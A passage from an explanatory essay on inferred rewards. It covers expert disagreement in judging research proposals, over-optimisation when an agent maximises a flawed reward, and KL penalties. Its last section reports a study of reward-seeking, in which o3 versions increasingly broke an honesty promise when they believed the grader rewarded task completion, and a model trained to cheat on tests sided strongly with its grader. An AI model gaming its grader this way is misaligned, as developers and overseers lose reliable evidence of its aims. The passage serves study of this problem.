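| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question that prompted it | 5% |
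| Other | 19% |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were clearly about what the experts valued. Others involved misreadings, which discussion can correct, or differences about facts, which later experiments might settle. A reward model trained on the original scores would treat all of these disagreements as differences in preference.

The best model, Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. The others ranged from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly better than chance. With only 92 pairs, the 60% figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and the pairs are not independent because they reuse 50 proposals. Fable 5's agreement with the experts rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

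A simple calculation shows what the 77% might mean. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.77 when p is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time. A judge that matched them 60% of the time would pick the better proposal in about 64% of pairs. If the experts share a mistaken assumption, they will agree more often and be right less often than this model predicts, and a judge that corrected their mistake would score lower.

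A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little for a considered opinion. The published schedule supports this estimate, with 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. The filters also removed the close calls, so the labels provide little information about the decisions where a research manager would most want advice.

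Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger dataset, *SoundnessBench*. They reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a leading conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. More labels reduce the effect of chance, but the reviewers had read the complete papers, so their scores may partly reflect results that the proposals don't contain.

### Why harder optimisation exposes errors

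A judge that is right 64% of the time can be useful for choosing between two proposals, but it is much riskier as a reward, because training pushes the agent toward whatever the judge scores highest, including behavior it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose an agent searches through many options whose real values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The inferred reward adds an independent error of the same size to each value. One option in 1,000 is worth 0 but gets a score of 10. The agent picks the option with the highest score.

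| Options searched | Average inferred score of the choice | Average real value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

A little search helps, because high scores usually go with high values. With more search, the agent is more likely to find one of the bad errors, and the real value falls while the score continues to rise. Researchers call this over-optimisation. A designer who sees only the score would think the largest search had worked best. Checking the reward on 100 random options beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem, because there is a 90% chance that none of them has a bad error.

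Rare large errors matter more than the size of the ordinary ones. Without the rare large error, the real value would keep rising as options are added, reaching 2.7 with 10,000 options, although the score would be twice that. A reward can therefore predict most of an expert's choices and still be dangerous to maximise. The false goal in Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward was a rare large error.

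Large errors are also most likely where there is little evidence, and maximisation tends to lead there, as it did with the sepsis agent. The *TASTE* results suggest how this could happen with language. When two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it, despite instructions not to in the experts' guide. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 such pairs. If developers used such a model as a judge, training would probably produce proposals that closely follow the wording of the question, whatever their merit as research.

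Google's route planner also searches through an enormous number of options, but several things limit the damage from errors in its rewards. Millions of recorded trips cover the roads where the planner is used, and the researchers started from the hand-tuned reward. They also didn't allow any road segment to have a positive reward, so a route can't score better by going round in circles. If a route leads to a locked gate, the driver will turn round.

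Developers of chatbots often limit the search by subtracting a penalty when the trained model, π, moves away from the original one, π₀:

total reward = inferred reward − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

If the trained model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original did, the penalty is 6.9β. A larger β makes it harder for training to exploit a rare error, but also harder to learn an unusual answer that really is better. In the example above, the best place to stop is around 100 options, but the designer can find it only by having the choices judged independently as the search grows.

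### Models that side with their grader

So far the agent has found errors by accident, by trying something that happened to score well. A language model may also learn to predict which outputs its grader, the automated process that scores them, will score highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

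Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. The researchers used documents rather than stating the grader's preference in the instructions, because a model might disbelieve the instructions or recognise a test. Both copies then faced the same coding task, which they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Any difference in their behaviour must come from their beliefs about the grader and the leadership.

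They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could be more honest than the early one, but only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers.

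Another experiment compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that had been trained to cheat on tests. On average, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points and the other by 86.

These results come from a single training run of o3 and one open model, and the strength of the trend in o3 varied between tests. The o3 versions tested were not the ones OpenAI released. The method measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but not whether the model wants approval for its own sake or for some further purpose. Still, the comparison between copies is good evidence that the beliefs caused the difference in behaviour, which transcripts of a model's reasoning could not establish.

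This kind of learning makes over-optimisation of an inferred reward worse. An agent that tries options at random needs about 1,000 attempts to find an error that affects one option in 1,000. A model that has learned what its judge tends to overrate can aim for the error and may find it in a few attempts. Højmark and colleagues warn that with a flawed grader, such a model optimises for what looks correct instead of what is correct. A model that has learned what its evaluators look for can also pass their tests, so good results become weaker evidence that the reward was right.

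The usual remedy is to add training examples where what the grader approves differs from what the developers want. To build them, someone has to notice the grader's mistakes and correct them. A model that correctly predicts what the corrected grader will approve then scores as well as a model with the intended aims, so training cannot distinguish the two. In coding, developers can find some of the grader's mistakes by running the program, but with a research proposal or a treatment plan, the experts who would have to find the mistakes are the people whose judgements produced the reward.
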